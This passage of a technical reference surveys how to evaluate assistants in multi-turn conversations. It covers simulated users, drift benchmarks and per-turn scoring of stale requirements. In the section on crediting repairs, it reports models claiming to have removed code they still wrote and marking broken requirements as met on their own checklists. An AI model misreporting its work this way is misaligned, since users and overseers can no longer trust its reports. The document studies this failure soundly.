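A model could keep track of every requirement in that scenario and still fail, because the test covers the user's purpose as well as her instructions. People checked 100 of the scenarios and found that 87 met all three standards for a fair test.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 software repairs, with a simulated developer giving further guidance after each attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most problems in one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6-Astra had fixed the most by the eighth (81.9%), so an agent's rank depends partly on how many turns it gets.

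These rates don't show how much conversation lowers either agent's performance, since the developer's first message may be vague and later ones may supply missing information. No one appears to have compared how Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6-Astra performs in conversation with a clean condition, where the agent gets the complete request at the start. UserSWE would be convenient for this comparison because 50 of its 72 tasks come from benchmarks that already contain the complete request.

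## Making the test's user behave like a person

In most of these tests a language model plays the user, and how it plays the part determines what the test measures. If the simulated user never objects to the page it receives in turn 10 of the budget conversation, the assistant gets no chance to repair the misunderstanding, so the test can't show whether it would have. The simulated user in the experiment by Laban and colleagues was nearly this passive. If the user instead restates everything in turn 9, asking for "one page, for parents, no table", the assistant can ignore the earlier turns and still get full marks.

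A test designer has at least five choices to make:

| Choice | One option | What goes wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's turns | A fixed script | The next message may not fit what the assistant just said |
| What the user volunteers | Every detail, unasked | The assistant never needs to ask |
| Whether the user corrects wrong assumptions | Always, and precisely | Repair looks easier than it is |
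| How much questioning the user tolerates | Any amount | Asking about everything becomes the best strategy |
| Whether the user announces changes of mind | Always | The assistant never has to notice one |

Having a model write the user's turns has drawbacks too. The turns fit the conversation better, but two assistants no longer receive the same messages, and the model may reveal something the designer meant to hide.

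### Drift-Bench++

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (September 2026) makes unusual choices on nearly all five. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts tasks from a simulated online shop called WebShop and from customer service tests for a retailer and an airline. A program can check the result of each task.

Each task becomes a set of conditions, and a graph links it to other goals the user might move to. For example, one shopper wants black wide-leg jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20, with a regular fit and tummy control. The benchmark has four names for such moves: refinement if the shopper also asks for "faux fur", relaxation if the size no longer matters, substitution if the jeans should now be grey, and pivot if the shopper turns to another jeans task. Some of these changes leave the correct answer unchanged, so an agent can't safely assume that any change of mind makes its previous answer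 wrong.

The user's opening request is also faulty. The faults come in four families, with 11 types between them: flaws of intention (an obscured goal), premise (a false assumption), parameter (a missing detail) and expression (ambiguous wording). A language model writes the faulty request, which then has to pass three checks:

1. Two models from different families, one of them the model that wrote the request, compare it with the true goal and must agree on what has changed.
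2. A program checks the wording, for example that a price the user is supposed to withhold doesn't appear.
3. The program carries out both the true goal and the literal request, and the results must differ in the way that fault predicts.

When the jeans shopper asks for "options that fit my budget" without giving the $20 limit, the number of acceptable purchases rises from 14 to 25. An indirect or rambling request, by contrast, should not change the answer. The checks rejected 31% of requests for the shop, 47% for the retailer and 48% for the airline, which suggests that telling a model to write a particular fault does not reliably produce it. The final benchmark has 2,543 requests.

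#### Patience and silent changes of goal

The user starts with about ten points of patience. A question uses up two points and a rejected proposal uses up four, while searching the shop uses none. When too few points remain for another question, the agent has to submit its best answer, so it must decide which questions are worth asking.

The user's goal has a 60% chance of changing at set levels of patience. A question from the agent can also prompt a change, much as "Do you need it in that size?" might make a real shopper reconsider. A prompted change uses up one of the scheduled opportunities, so agents that ask more don't face more changes in total.

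The user doesn't announce these changes, but their later answers reflect the new goal. In one retail conversation, the agent read back an exchange the customer had asked for, and the customer replied, "Oh, wait, that's not the exchange I need actually!" The goal had changed after the agent's previous question, and reading the request back revealed the change before the agent did anything irreversible.

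Silence can also make the test unfair. When the agent proposes an answer, any change that is due takes effect before the program marks the answer. A proposal can therefore be right when the agent writes it but wrong by the time the program marks it, with nothing in the conversation to show why. In such cases, the test measures how well an agent recovers from a rejection, and perhaps its luck, more than how well it follows the user.

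#### Five decision styles

The simulated users have five styles, adapted from a psychological scale of how people make decisions. A program controls what the user wants, reveals and accepts, and the language model mainly puts this into words.

| Style | Details revealed per answer | Chance of adding an unasked detail | Chance of refusing to answer | Starting patience | Chance of explaining a rejection | Chance that a relevant question prompts a change |
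|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Dependent | 2 | 35% | 0% | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| Avoidant | 1 | 0% | 50% | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Intuitive | 1 | 20% | 10% | 9 | 30% | 50% |
| Spontaneous | 1 | 30% | 5% | 7 | 40% | 60% |

The designers describe these settings as stress tests, not as estimates of how common each kind of user is.

#### What GRIP measures

The benchmark reports four groups of scores, called GRIP, and never combines them:

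- Grounding covers success on the task. It separates successes in which the agent first recovered every hidden requirement from those in which it inferred some of them. (This is not grounding in Clark's sense.)
- Role-realism tests whether judges who see only the user's messages can identify its style, and whether two conversations in one style seem to come from the same person.
- Inquiry covers how many questions sought something still unknown, how often the agent recovered the whole hidden goal, and how much patience was left.
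- Persistence covers what happens after a change that alters the right answer: how often the agent succeeds, how many turns it needs, and how many of its failures would have been correct under the old goal. The last of these is called staleness.

Staleness comes closest to measuring stale requirements directly, because the program marks the failed answer again against the goal the user has abandoned.

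#### Results

The table gives success rates for three agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each working with a rational user. The first never asks questions, and the second asks when unsure. The third also keeps a list of requirements, checks its proposals against the list, and records lessons from earlier tasks.

| Setting | Goal | Never asks | Asks | Asks, keeps a list and learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
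| Shop | Fixed | 61.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Shop | May change | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retailer | Fixed | 73.4% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Retailer | May change | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Airline | Fixed | 56.9% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Airline | May change | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

The list and the lessons added three or four points when the goal could change, but made almost no difference when it was fixed. This gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but it is probably real, because the third agent did best in 14 of 15 combinations of setting and underlying model.

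Staleness varied much more between settings. Of these agents' failures after a change, 66–74% at the retailer would have been correct under the old goal, compared with 35–42% at the airline and 8–10% in the shop. In most of the retail failures, then, the agent did what the customer used to want, though some may have been unavoidable because the change was silent.

The simulated user's style sometimes affected the success rate more than the choice of model did. At the retailer, the agent that simply asks succeeded 41% of the time with avoidant users and 77% with dependent ones, on the same tasks. When its underlying model was replaced with any of four others, including GPT-5.5, its success rate stayed between 63% and 69%. In the other two settings, style and model had roughly similar effects. A published success rate may therefore depend as much on the simulated user as on the assistant.

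#### The check against deployed sessions

To find out whether these problems occur in practice, the designers examined 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from a commercial agent platform. They counted a problem only when two language models agreed on it, and reported a mismatch between request and intent in 23.7% of sessions. All four families of fault and all four kinds of change appeared. Sessions with a mismatch had more tool calls and lower quality scores.

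This is good evidence that users make faulty requests and change their goals. It doesn't validate the patience budget or the decision styles, and it can't validate silent changes, because the judges could find a change only if a later message revealed it. The judges could tell the five simulated styles apart far more often than chance, but that doesn't show that the styles resemble those of real customers.

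### How simulated users differ from people

The usual way to simulate a user is to tell an assistant model to act as one. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared this method with UserLM-8b, a small model they trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's side.

| Measure | GPT-4o told to act as a user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks it for the answer | 39% | 94% |
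| Keeps to its question when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% |
| Repeats details the task needs | 9% | 54% |
| Adds demands of its own | 1% | 44% |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1 | 64 |

The second row matters most for measuring drift. In one example, the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it isn't sure and offers to talk about unusual instruments. GPT-4o, playing the user, went along with such offers fairly often. If the simulated user changes goals this way, the test won't detect that the assistant is leading people away from what they wanted. Using a stronger assistant to play the user doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the first two measures.

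Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but had no real users attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant may sometimes have failed because it never received a necessary detail. The simulated user could also add a demand, such as calling a function "rabbit", that made a correct program fail the original grader.

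Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with people in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, and had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks. In maths, people's messages averaged 16 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 90 when it reasoned before each message. They then gave GPT-4o a profile of the person it was imitating, covering traits such as message length, how the person gave feedback and what they already knew. With the best profiles, the correlation between the assistants' ratings in simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

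Interaction style mattered more than writing style. In maths, a profile of interaction style alone worked best, while writing style alone had little effect. There is therefore not much point in adding spelling mistakes to a simulated user that otherwise behaves like an assistant. Adding more traits also made GPT-4o follow the interaction traits less reliably. The profiles came from the conversations GPT-4o was imitating, which probably makes the task easier than inventing a realistic new user.

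People also vary a lot. In 35% of pairs where two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, one reached the right answer and the other didn't. One simulated user per task can't represent that variation.

Even people find it hard to simulate other people. *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues, 2020) used conversation analysis to compare 63 real calls to veterinary practices with 48 calls from mystery shoppers, whom companies hire to pose as customers. Real callers mostly wanted an appointment, while the shoppers almost always asked what something cost, although nobody had scripted this. Real calls lasted 1 minute 50 seconds on average, and the shoppers' calls lasted 1 minute 18 seconds. Owners gave the pet's name without being asked in 17 of the real calls, but none of the shoppers did.

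Some of these differences follow from the reason for calling, since a receptionist needs a pet's name to book an appointment but not to quote a price. The shoppers had different reasons for calling because they had no sick animal. When a receptionist offered one of them an appointment for a puppy's vaccinations, the shopper said "probably not right now". Stokoe and colleagues attribute such differences to the caller's stake in the call. A simulated user has no stake either, which may be why it readily accepts a change of subject. It might help to give it a reason for the request, such as parents who will read the budget page before a meeting, so that it objects to a page that wouldn't serve them. A designer would have to test this.

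### What users do when a coding agent goes wrong

Logs of real work show what a simulated user should be able to do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user messages. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

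Baumann and colleagues also had a language model classify each session by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal but corrects the details. Users were labelled as changing their goal partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. These figures probably miss many small changes, because each session got only one label. Still, a realistic simulated user for a coding test should correct the agent much more often than it changes its goal. Drift-Bench++ has a 60% chance of a change at each opportunity, so it is better for studying what agents do after a change than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

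In the 50 lowest-rated sessions, Baumann and colleagues often found that the user had interrupted and left before the agent produced anything useful, or that the agent had done work unrelated to the request. A simulated user that always stays to the end can't reproduce those early exits.

The developers were early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so they may be unusually demanding. WildChat users gave negative feedback far less often, so a designer should take the rates from the setting the test is meant to simulate.

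### Validating a simulated user against real transcripts

A simulated user that corrects the assistant as often as people do may still be unrealistic if the assistant in the test makes fewer mistakes. The comparison should therefore start from the same assistant replies:

1. Draw a random sample of real conversations from the setting you care about, and set half aside for a final check.
2. Cut each conversation after one assistant reply. Include replies that misread the user, replies that don't, and some points just before the user changed task.
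3. Give the simulated user the conversation up to the cut, with the user's goal as far as you can establish it from the earlier turns, and have it write the next message. It must not see what the real user wrote.
4. Mix the real and simulated messages and have two people code them without knowing which is which. For a correction, they record whether the user names the misreading, supplies the right detail or only says that something is wrong. For a dropped requirement, they record whether the user withdraws it openly or just stops pursuing it. For a switch, they record whether the user announces it and whether the old task is finished.
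5. Compare the rates for each kind of reply, adjust the simulated user, and repeat the comparison on the conversations you set aside.

Suppose you get these invented results from 100 replies that visibly misread the user:

| What the user does next | Real users | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Says what is wrong | 18 | 71 |
| Says only that something is wrong | 14 | 3 |
| Carries on and drops the point | 41 | 22 |
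| Switches task or leaves | 27 | 4 |

In 100 cases each where the assistant misreads the user, the simulated user objects 74 times and real users object 32 times. The 95% interval for that difference is roughly 30 to 55 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Nearly all the simulated objections also identify the problem, which real users do less often. An assistant tested with this simulated user would therefore look better at repair than it is. Testing the simulated user on replies without a misreading would show whether it also objects to problems that don't exist.

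Small differences between single messages add up over a conversation, so it is also worth running whole conversations and comparing their length, how they end and when the user reveals each requirement. If the budget allows, a few dozen people can use two or three of the assistants for tasks of their own, to check whether the assistants rank in the same order with real users as with the simulated one. It helps to ask these people afterwards what they wanted and whether they got it, because a log doesn't show whether someone who stopped mentioning the table had changed her mind or given up.

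## Scoring drift at every turn

Suppose three more people ask for the budget summary, and a program passes each summary because it fits on one page and has no table. In the first conversation, the assistant missed that the summary was now for parents instead of the board, but it noticed its mistake and revised its outline. In the second, the user had to correct it four times. In the third, the user sent parents a summary that still listed the decisions the board has to make, without noticing the mistake. All three conversations get the same score as one in which nothing went wrong.

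### Interactive probes

You can also score a short sequence of actions, rather than a single reply or a whole conversation. In *Interactive probes*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) propose the interactive probe, a test of how a dialogue system handles one type of sequence. They argue that the usual measures, such as humanness, coherence and fluency, don't target particular abilities and rarely show developers what to improve. They sketch the first probes for repair and for tellings, in which one person tells the other about something.

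A repair probe for the budget task could have four turns. The user asks for a page for parents, the tester inserts a page written for the board, the user writes "No, I mean one that parents will read", and the assistant replies. Only the last reply is scored. The tester can then make the correction vaguer ("That's not what I asked for") and see whether the assistant still finds the problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues also used four-turn sequences, but they tested challenges rather than corrections.

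A probe like this shows whether an assistant can make a repair, but not how often it needs to make one or whether the repair lasts. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that tests of interaction must assess the process and whether the system can recover. Assessing both requires a record of the whole conversation.

### A scorecard for each turn

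The scorecard below is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has validated it as a whole. It compares two sets at each assistant turn. G contains the active requirements, and H contains the requirements the assistant acts on. A third set, W, contains everything the user has replaced or withdrawn so far and not asked for again. There are three kinds of error:

- Stale items are in both H and W (H ∩ W).
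- Omitted items are in G but not in H (G ∖ H).
- Invented items are in H but in neither of the other sets (H ∖ (G ∪ W)).

You report stale and invented items as shares of H, and omitted items as a share of G.

In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) similarly distinguishes "omission" from "residue" and points out that measuring only active requirements can't detect residue. *SEQUOR* (2026), for example, passes a turn only if the reply meets every active requirement. That standard is strict, but a page for parents could meet it and still contain an unwanted table and glossary.

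The two kinds of error can also move in opposite directions. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, to list the current requirements and then follow them. They tested it on conversations where the user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. The share of active rules it followed rose from 79.9% to 85.3%, but the share of withdrawn rules it still followed also rose, from 13.0% to 24.6%. A score for active rules alone would have shown only the improvement.

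Omissions and stale items also developed differently in these experiments, with omissions building up over the conversation and stale items appearing as soon as the user changed something. Before training, the model followed 88.7% of active rules in its first reply and 65.3% in its eighth, while the share of withdrawn rules it followed stayed between 9% and 13%. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) likewise found that a model was no more likely to follow a withdrawn requirement several turns later than right after the withdrawal.

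### Scoring the budget conversation

| Turn | Active requirements | What the assistant acts on | Stale | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summary, one page, for the board | The same | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | Summary, one page, for the board, table | The same | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | Summary, one page, for parents, table | Unclear, as it promises simple language but leaves the outline alone | – | – | – |
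| 8 | Summary, one page, for parents | Unclear, as it only defines "fund balance" | – | – | – |
| 10 | Summary, one page, for parents | Summary, one page, for the board, table, glossary | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

In turn 10, the board and the table are stale items, the glossary is invented, and the parents are omitted. The assistant's failure to change the readers from the board to the parents counts twice, as a stale item and an omitted one, while its failure to drop the table counts once. It is therefore better to keep the three counts separate, which also helps you see which kind of change the assistant missed.

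Turns 6 and 8 have dashes because the replies don't show which readers the assistant was writing for. Entering zeros instead would let an assistant improve its score by saying less.

The shares depend on how finely you divide the requirements. Here, the outline from turn 2 counts as part of the summary. If you listed its three headings separately, and the page followed them, the assistant would be acting on eight items, three of them stale because parents don't need the board's decisions. You can compare two assistants only if you divide their requirements by the same rules.

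Three more measures describe what happens after an error:

- **Turns from error to first repair.** The conversation ends at turn 10, so the entry is "no repair by turn 10". If the user objects in turn 11, the repair comes one turn after the error became visible and five turns after turn 6, where it may have begun. It is worth recording both.
- **Share of repairs begun by the user.** An objection in turn 11 would make this one out of one. Turn 5 doesn't count, since it is a change of mind. The acts that Shaikh and colleagues coded cover both parties' messages, so they offer a starting point for this count.
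- **Whether the correction still holds.** You could check this three user messages later with a task that depends on the correction, such as the covering email. A question about the district's total spending would reveal nothing.

Some conversations end before anyone repairs the error. If you leave these out when you average the delay before repair, an assistant whose users give up can look quick to recover. A better measure is the share of all visible errors that someone repairs within, say, two turns.

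### Inferring the requirements from the output

Column three of the table is based on reading the assistant's replies. The replies are usually the best place to start, since the user receives them and not the assistant's idea of the task. Reading them works well for the table and the glossary, which are either present or missing.

The method works less well for prohibitions. Suppose a user says "don't use the first person" and later withdraws the rule. A reply without "I" or "we" may mean that the assistant is still obeying, or that it had no reason to use those words. In Yang's simulated conversations, 37.8% of the requirements that no longer applied were pure prohibitions, so Yang left them out of the count. Yang also made an exception for cases where one reply can satisfy both the original requirement and its replacement. If the user changes a limit of 500 words to 800, a 400-word reply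 obeys both, so it isn't evidence that the assistant is still following the old limit.

Varshney and Yadav handle the same problem by measuring how often the model follows each kind of rule without being asked. Replies avoided a given forbidden word about 94% of the time by chance, so that rule couldn't count as stale. They kept only the rules the model followed by chance at most 10% of the time. You could do this for the glossary too, by requesting several budget summaries without mentioning "fund balance" and counting how many include a glossary.

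### Asking the assistant

You can also ask the assistant what it thinks the user wants, as Tack and colleagues did after each turn. The answer is easy to compare with the active requirements, but it may not match what the assistant does.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with 38 research briefs, each containing five to eight firm requirements. A simulated researcher asked for a proposal and then pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief. Seven models did so with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but their final proposals often departed from the brief. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, models restated the brief correctly but stretched or broke a requirement in 7.9% (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of these conversations. In most of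 these cases, the model stretched a requirement rather than breaking it.

The model trained by Varshney and Yadav showed a similar split. It listed the requirements exactly right in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rule, but followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as it had before training. If the budget assistant answers "a page for parents", it can work out who the readers are, but it may still not write for them.

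Asking can also prevent the drift you are trying to measure, because the answer becomes part of the conversation and reminds the model of the task. When Kruthof had models go over the brief twice during the conversation, the rate at which Qwen3-235B restated the brief but didn't follow it fell from 55.4% to 36.0%. The rate hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B, so asking would distort some models' scores more than others'.

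Asking a model what the user wants may even make its replies worse. Varshney and Yadav told the untrained Llama 3.1 8B to write down the current requirements before each reply. Its lists were almost never right, and the share of active rules it followed fell from 79.3% to 58.7%. In another experiment, they gave it a correct list. It followed withdrawn rules 38.0% of the time when the list included them under a "do not follow" heading, compared with 14.8% when the list left them out. A question like "Does the user still want a table?" might therefore lead the model to produce a table the user no longer wants.

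The solution is to ask the question in a copy of the conversation, as Kruthof did for the restatements. You copy everything up to the turn you want to check, add the question, save the answer, and continue the original conversation without either.

A related method has the model keep a running list of the user's requirements and compares each answer with it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) counts drift when the listed requirements are compatible but the answer breaks one, and contradiction when the requirements can't all hold at once. But if the list still says "for the board" when the user no longer wants that, a page for the board will match it, so you also need to compare the answer with what the user wants. The paper does this in a separate accuracy score.

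### Changing one requirement

If you can rerun the model, you can change one part of the conversation and see whether the output changes. Zhu replaces one requirement with neutral text of the same length in the same place and generates the answer again. The effect of requirement C is:

B = P(answer meets C | full text) − P(answer meets C | C replaced)

This could help explain the glossary. You replace the question about "fund balance" in turn 7 with an unrelated question of similar length, let the assistant answer it, and continue to turn 10. Suppose the glossary appears in 16 of 20 runs with the original question and 4 of 20 with the new one. The effect would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, good evidence that the assistant took the original question as a reason to add definitions. This test is like the replays by Li and colleagues, except that it changes a user's message.

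An effect near zero is harder to interpret. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information at a time and warns that this method measures whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model relied on it internally. If the assistant would have kept the summary to one page anyway, replacing "on one page" changes nothing, even though the assistant may have taken the limit into account.

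The method is also expensive. Zhu needed about 21 samples to diagnose each requirement, and the full procedure cost about 15 times as much per task as an ordinary run. Deleting the requirement instead of replacing it is not a safe shortcut, because the two methods agreed no better than chance in a comparison of only ten requirements. It makes sense to score most turns from the output, ask the assistant in a copy of the conversation to find out whether it could have got a turn right, and save replacement for a few unexplained errors.

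### Users' next messages as labels

Each turn gives evidence of how the speaker understood the previous one, so the user's next message might show whether the assistant's reply was right. Logs contain millions of such messages, and using them would save a lot of manual coding.

Researchers disagree on which messages count as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 85 of 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards. *WildReward* found explicit feedback in only about 18% of follow-up messages from the same collection. The samples differ, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues include rephrased requests and requests for missing information, and class most of these as negative. By that standard, "Add a table of spending by department" in turn 3 might count as a complaint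 about the outline, even though the user was only adding something she wanted.

Two people applying the feedback categories agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on the same conversations. It found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Praise was also misleading, because users sometimes thanked a model for going along with a harmful request.

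*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) had a better standard for comparison because users marked which ChatGPT replies dissatisfied them. In 107 English conversations, 17.8% of user messages came straight after such a reply. On a measure where guessing would score 17.8%, the best method scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message, and 19.9% when also given the reply before it. In one case, it apparently misclassified an ordinary change of topic as a complaint.

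Some of the examples would mislead even a careful reader. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the reply, and then asked for "5 more". A Japanese user wrote "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television" but hadn't marked the reply as dissatisfying, so a correction doesn't always mean the user is unhappy. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped in English but not clearly in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples were very small.

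Silence is even harder to interpret. A user who says nothing about an error may not have noticed it, may not care, may have given up, or may have fixed the page herself. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which labels developers' messages to a coding assistant, has a "Cannot Judge" category for cases such as a new error message pasted without comment. This avoids counting silence as success, but it doesn't solve the problem. Turn 9 of the budget conversation begins with "Thanks", which these rules treat as a sign of satisfaction, although the user is probably thanking the assistant only for the definition.

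van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025), in *Measure only what is measurable*, argue that researchers should first ask whether a conversation contains enough information for the thing they want to measure. A full transcript may show whether the task succeeded, but a few clicks on a chatbot's buttons say almost nothing about how the user felt. If the transcript isn't enough, they recommend a questionnaire. For the scorecard, a clear objection is good evidence that something went wrong, but the lack of one should never turn a dash into a zero.

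### How far to trust a model as judge

A language model can compare each reply with the list of requirements much faster than a person can, but its marks depend heavily on which model you choose. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the same proposals on a scale from 0 to 4, and GPT-5.4's marks were 0.535 points lower on average. Both judges scored proposals as less faithful to the brief under pressure and ranked the same model first, but one ranked Llama 3.3 70B last and the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 last. A model judge may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of a test than for reporting how often an assistant fails.

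People also found violations that the judge missed. Across 486 requirements that both checked, people marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. When stretched requirements counted too, people found 61 problems and the judge found 26.

The opposite error becomes serious when a conversation contains many old requirements. In Yang's simulations, mistakes by the judge would have been enough to reject 77.8% of turns with 18 requirements that no longer applied. You can see how this happens with a simple calculation. If a judge wrongly calls each item stale with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n items is:

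1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.08 and n = 18, the chance of at least one error is about 78%, so a judge that scores 92% of individual items correctly would find a fault in most good turns. Yang reduced the problem by counting an item as stale only when the judge gave it at least 0.75 out of 1, because most of the mistaken scores were 0.25 or 0.5.

A program is usually the better choice for any requirement it can check. Zhu's programs agreed with human coders on all 713 answers the programs could read. For the budget page, a program can check the length and look for a table, but deciding whether the text suits parents takes judgment. Hand checks of a model judge should include items it passed as well as those it failed. Overall agreement can be misleading here too. In Kruthof's study, programs and the model judge agreed on 96.3% of the items they both checked, but kappa was only 0.16.

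### Giving credit for repairs without rewarding apologies

Developers often train assistants on the measures they use to test them, and an assistant can score well on some measures of repair without repairing anything. An assistant that apologises after every objection would have a very short delay before repair. One that keeps asking "Did I get that right?" would lower the share of repairs begun by the user. *Reading Between the Lines* treats an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user's previous message expressed dissatisfaction, so needless apologies would also produce false labels of dissatisfaction.

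Zhu found an extreme form of empty acknowledgement. The user asked for several extra functions in a program and later withdrew one. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote the withdrawn function anyway, occasionally next to a comment that the function had been removed. This happened in 1.1% of cases when the user had asked for two extra functions, and in 40.3% when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models never did this in about 600 attempts each, so the error may be rare in current assistants. But the commercial models in Kruthof's study did something similar on a harder task. Their final checklists included 229 requirements that their proposals had stretched or broken, and they marked 223 of these as met.

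Credit should therefore depend on what changes in the output. Suppose the user writes in turn 11, "No, I mean a page for parents, and no table":

| What the assistant does | Stale items left | Credit for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises and sends the same page | Board, table | None |
| Apologises, removes the table and changes only the greeting | Board | For the table only |
| Rewrites the page for parents and removes the table, without apologising | None | Full |
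| Does the same, but lets it run to two pages | None | Full, with a new omission |

Scoring can also discourage needless repairs. *Pardon?* (2026), a test for models that listen to speech, gives credit for answering when the recording contains enough information and for starting a repair when it doesn't, so a model that always asked the speaker to repeat the question would do badly.

Leaving one kind of error out of the score can make that error more common. Varshney and Yadav further trained their model on pairs of good and bad replies. When the bad replies only broke active rules, the share of withdrawn rules the model followed rose from 24.6% to 28.4%. When most of the bad replies followed withdrawn rules instead, that share fell to 9.4%.

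## Working out which human mechanism is missing

The scorecard shows that the assistant in the budget conversation wrote for the wrong readers, but not why. A person doing the same job might have asked what parents needed to know, restated the request before writing, or thrown out the old outline when the readers changed. To find out which of these practices a model lacks, you can do one of them for the model and measure how much its performance recovers.

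A practice may be missing because the model can't do it, or because it can but doesn't unless someone tells or trains it to. The interface may also prevent it, as when an agent works overnight and has nobody to ask. Finding out which explanation applies is useful because an extra instruction helps only if the model already has the ability.

For turn 10, you could rerun the conversation with each of these changes:

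| Change before turn 10 | Likeliest explanation if the page is now right |
|---|---|
| Tell the assistant to list what the user currently wants and then write | It could work out the requirements but didn't by default |
| Give it the correct list | It had trouble working out the requirements |
| Give it the correct list and remove the earlier conversation | The old text influenced it even when it had the right requirements |
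| Let it ask a question first, if the original set-up demanded a page in every reply | The set-up left no opening |

The first three changes give progressively more help, so the first one that works is the most informative. It still doesn't prove the cause, because a correct list of requirements might fix the page even if the assistant had already worked them out and then ignored them.

### Repeating the request

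*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested two ways of reminding a model of what the user has said. In the recap condition, the user reveals the request piece by piece as usual, then repeats all the pieces in one final message. In the snowball condition, each message repeats every earlier piece and adds a new one. The table gives average scores on the four tasks graded pass or fail.

| Model | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Recap | Snowball |
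|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while the snowball recovered 31% and 18%. The paper reports a snowball benefit of 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. The recap's lead is surprising because the last message contains the whole request in both conditions. Part of the lead may come from the extra attempt the recap allows, since a right answer at any point counts as a success. The recap is also less realistic, because it requires knowing in advance which message will be the last.

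GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the pieces arrived in a single message and 76.6 when the same pieces arrived together at the end of a conversation. The latest message contained everything it needed both times, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the second score. This fits the paper's advice that users ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

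Tack and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder on GPT 5.5, using database questions from their benchmark of changing requests. In the prompt recap, they told the model at every turn to list the applicable conditions before answering. In the oracle recap, they gave it the current task and the current value of each condition. "Oracle" means that this information came from the test program, which had the right answer.

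Both reminders helped. In conversations where the task changed twice, the oracle recap raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for complete requests. The remaining difference is only five questions out of 100 and could be chance, although GPT 5.5 also stayed below 80% in the other kinds of conversation.

The prompt recap tests the model's habits better because it adds no information about the task. Its success suggests that GPT 5.5 can do some of this tracking but doesn't always do it unprompted. In Varshney and Yadav's experiments, the same kind of instruction made the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B perform worse because the lists it wrote were almost never right. It's more likely that Llama couldn't do the tracking without training.

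### Separating what the user wants from doing the task

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* divides the assistant's work into inferring what the user wants and carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, R is a response, and I is a possible reading of what the user wants. P(I | C) is the chance that the model arrives at that reading, and P(R | I) is the chance that it then produces that response. Suppose a model works out what the user wants in 60% of conversations and, when it does, completes the request 90% of the time. If a wrong reading always leads to a wrong answer, the model succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of conversations.

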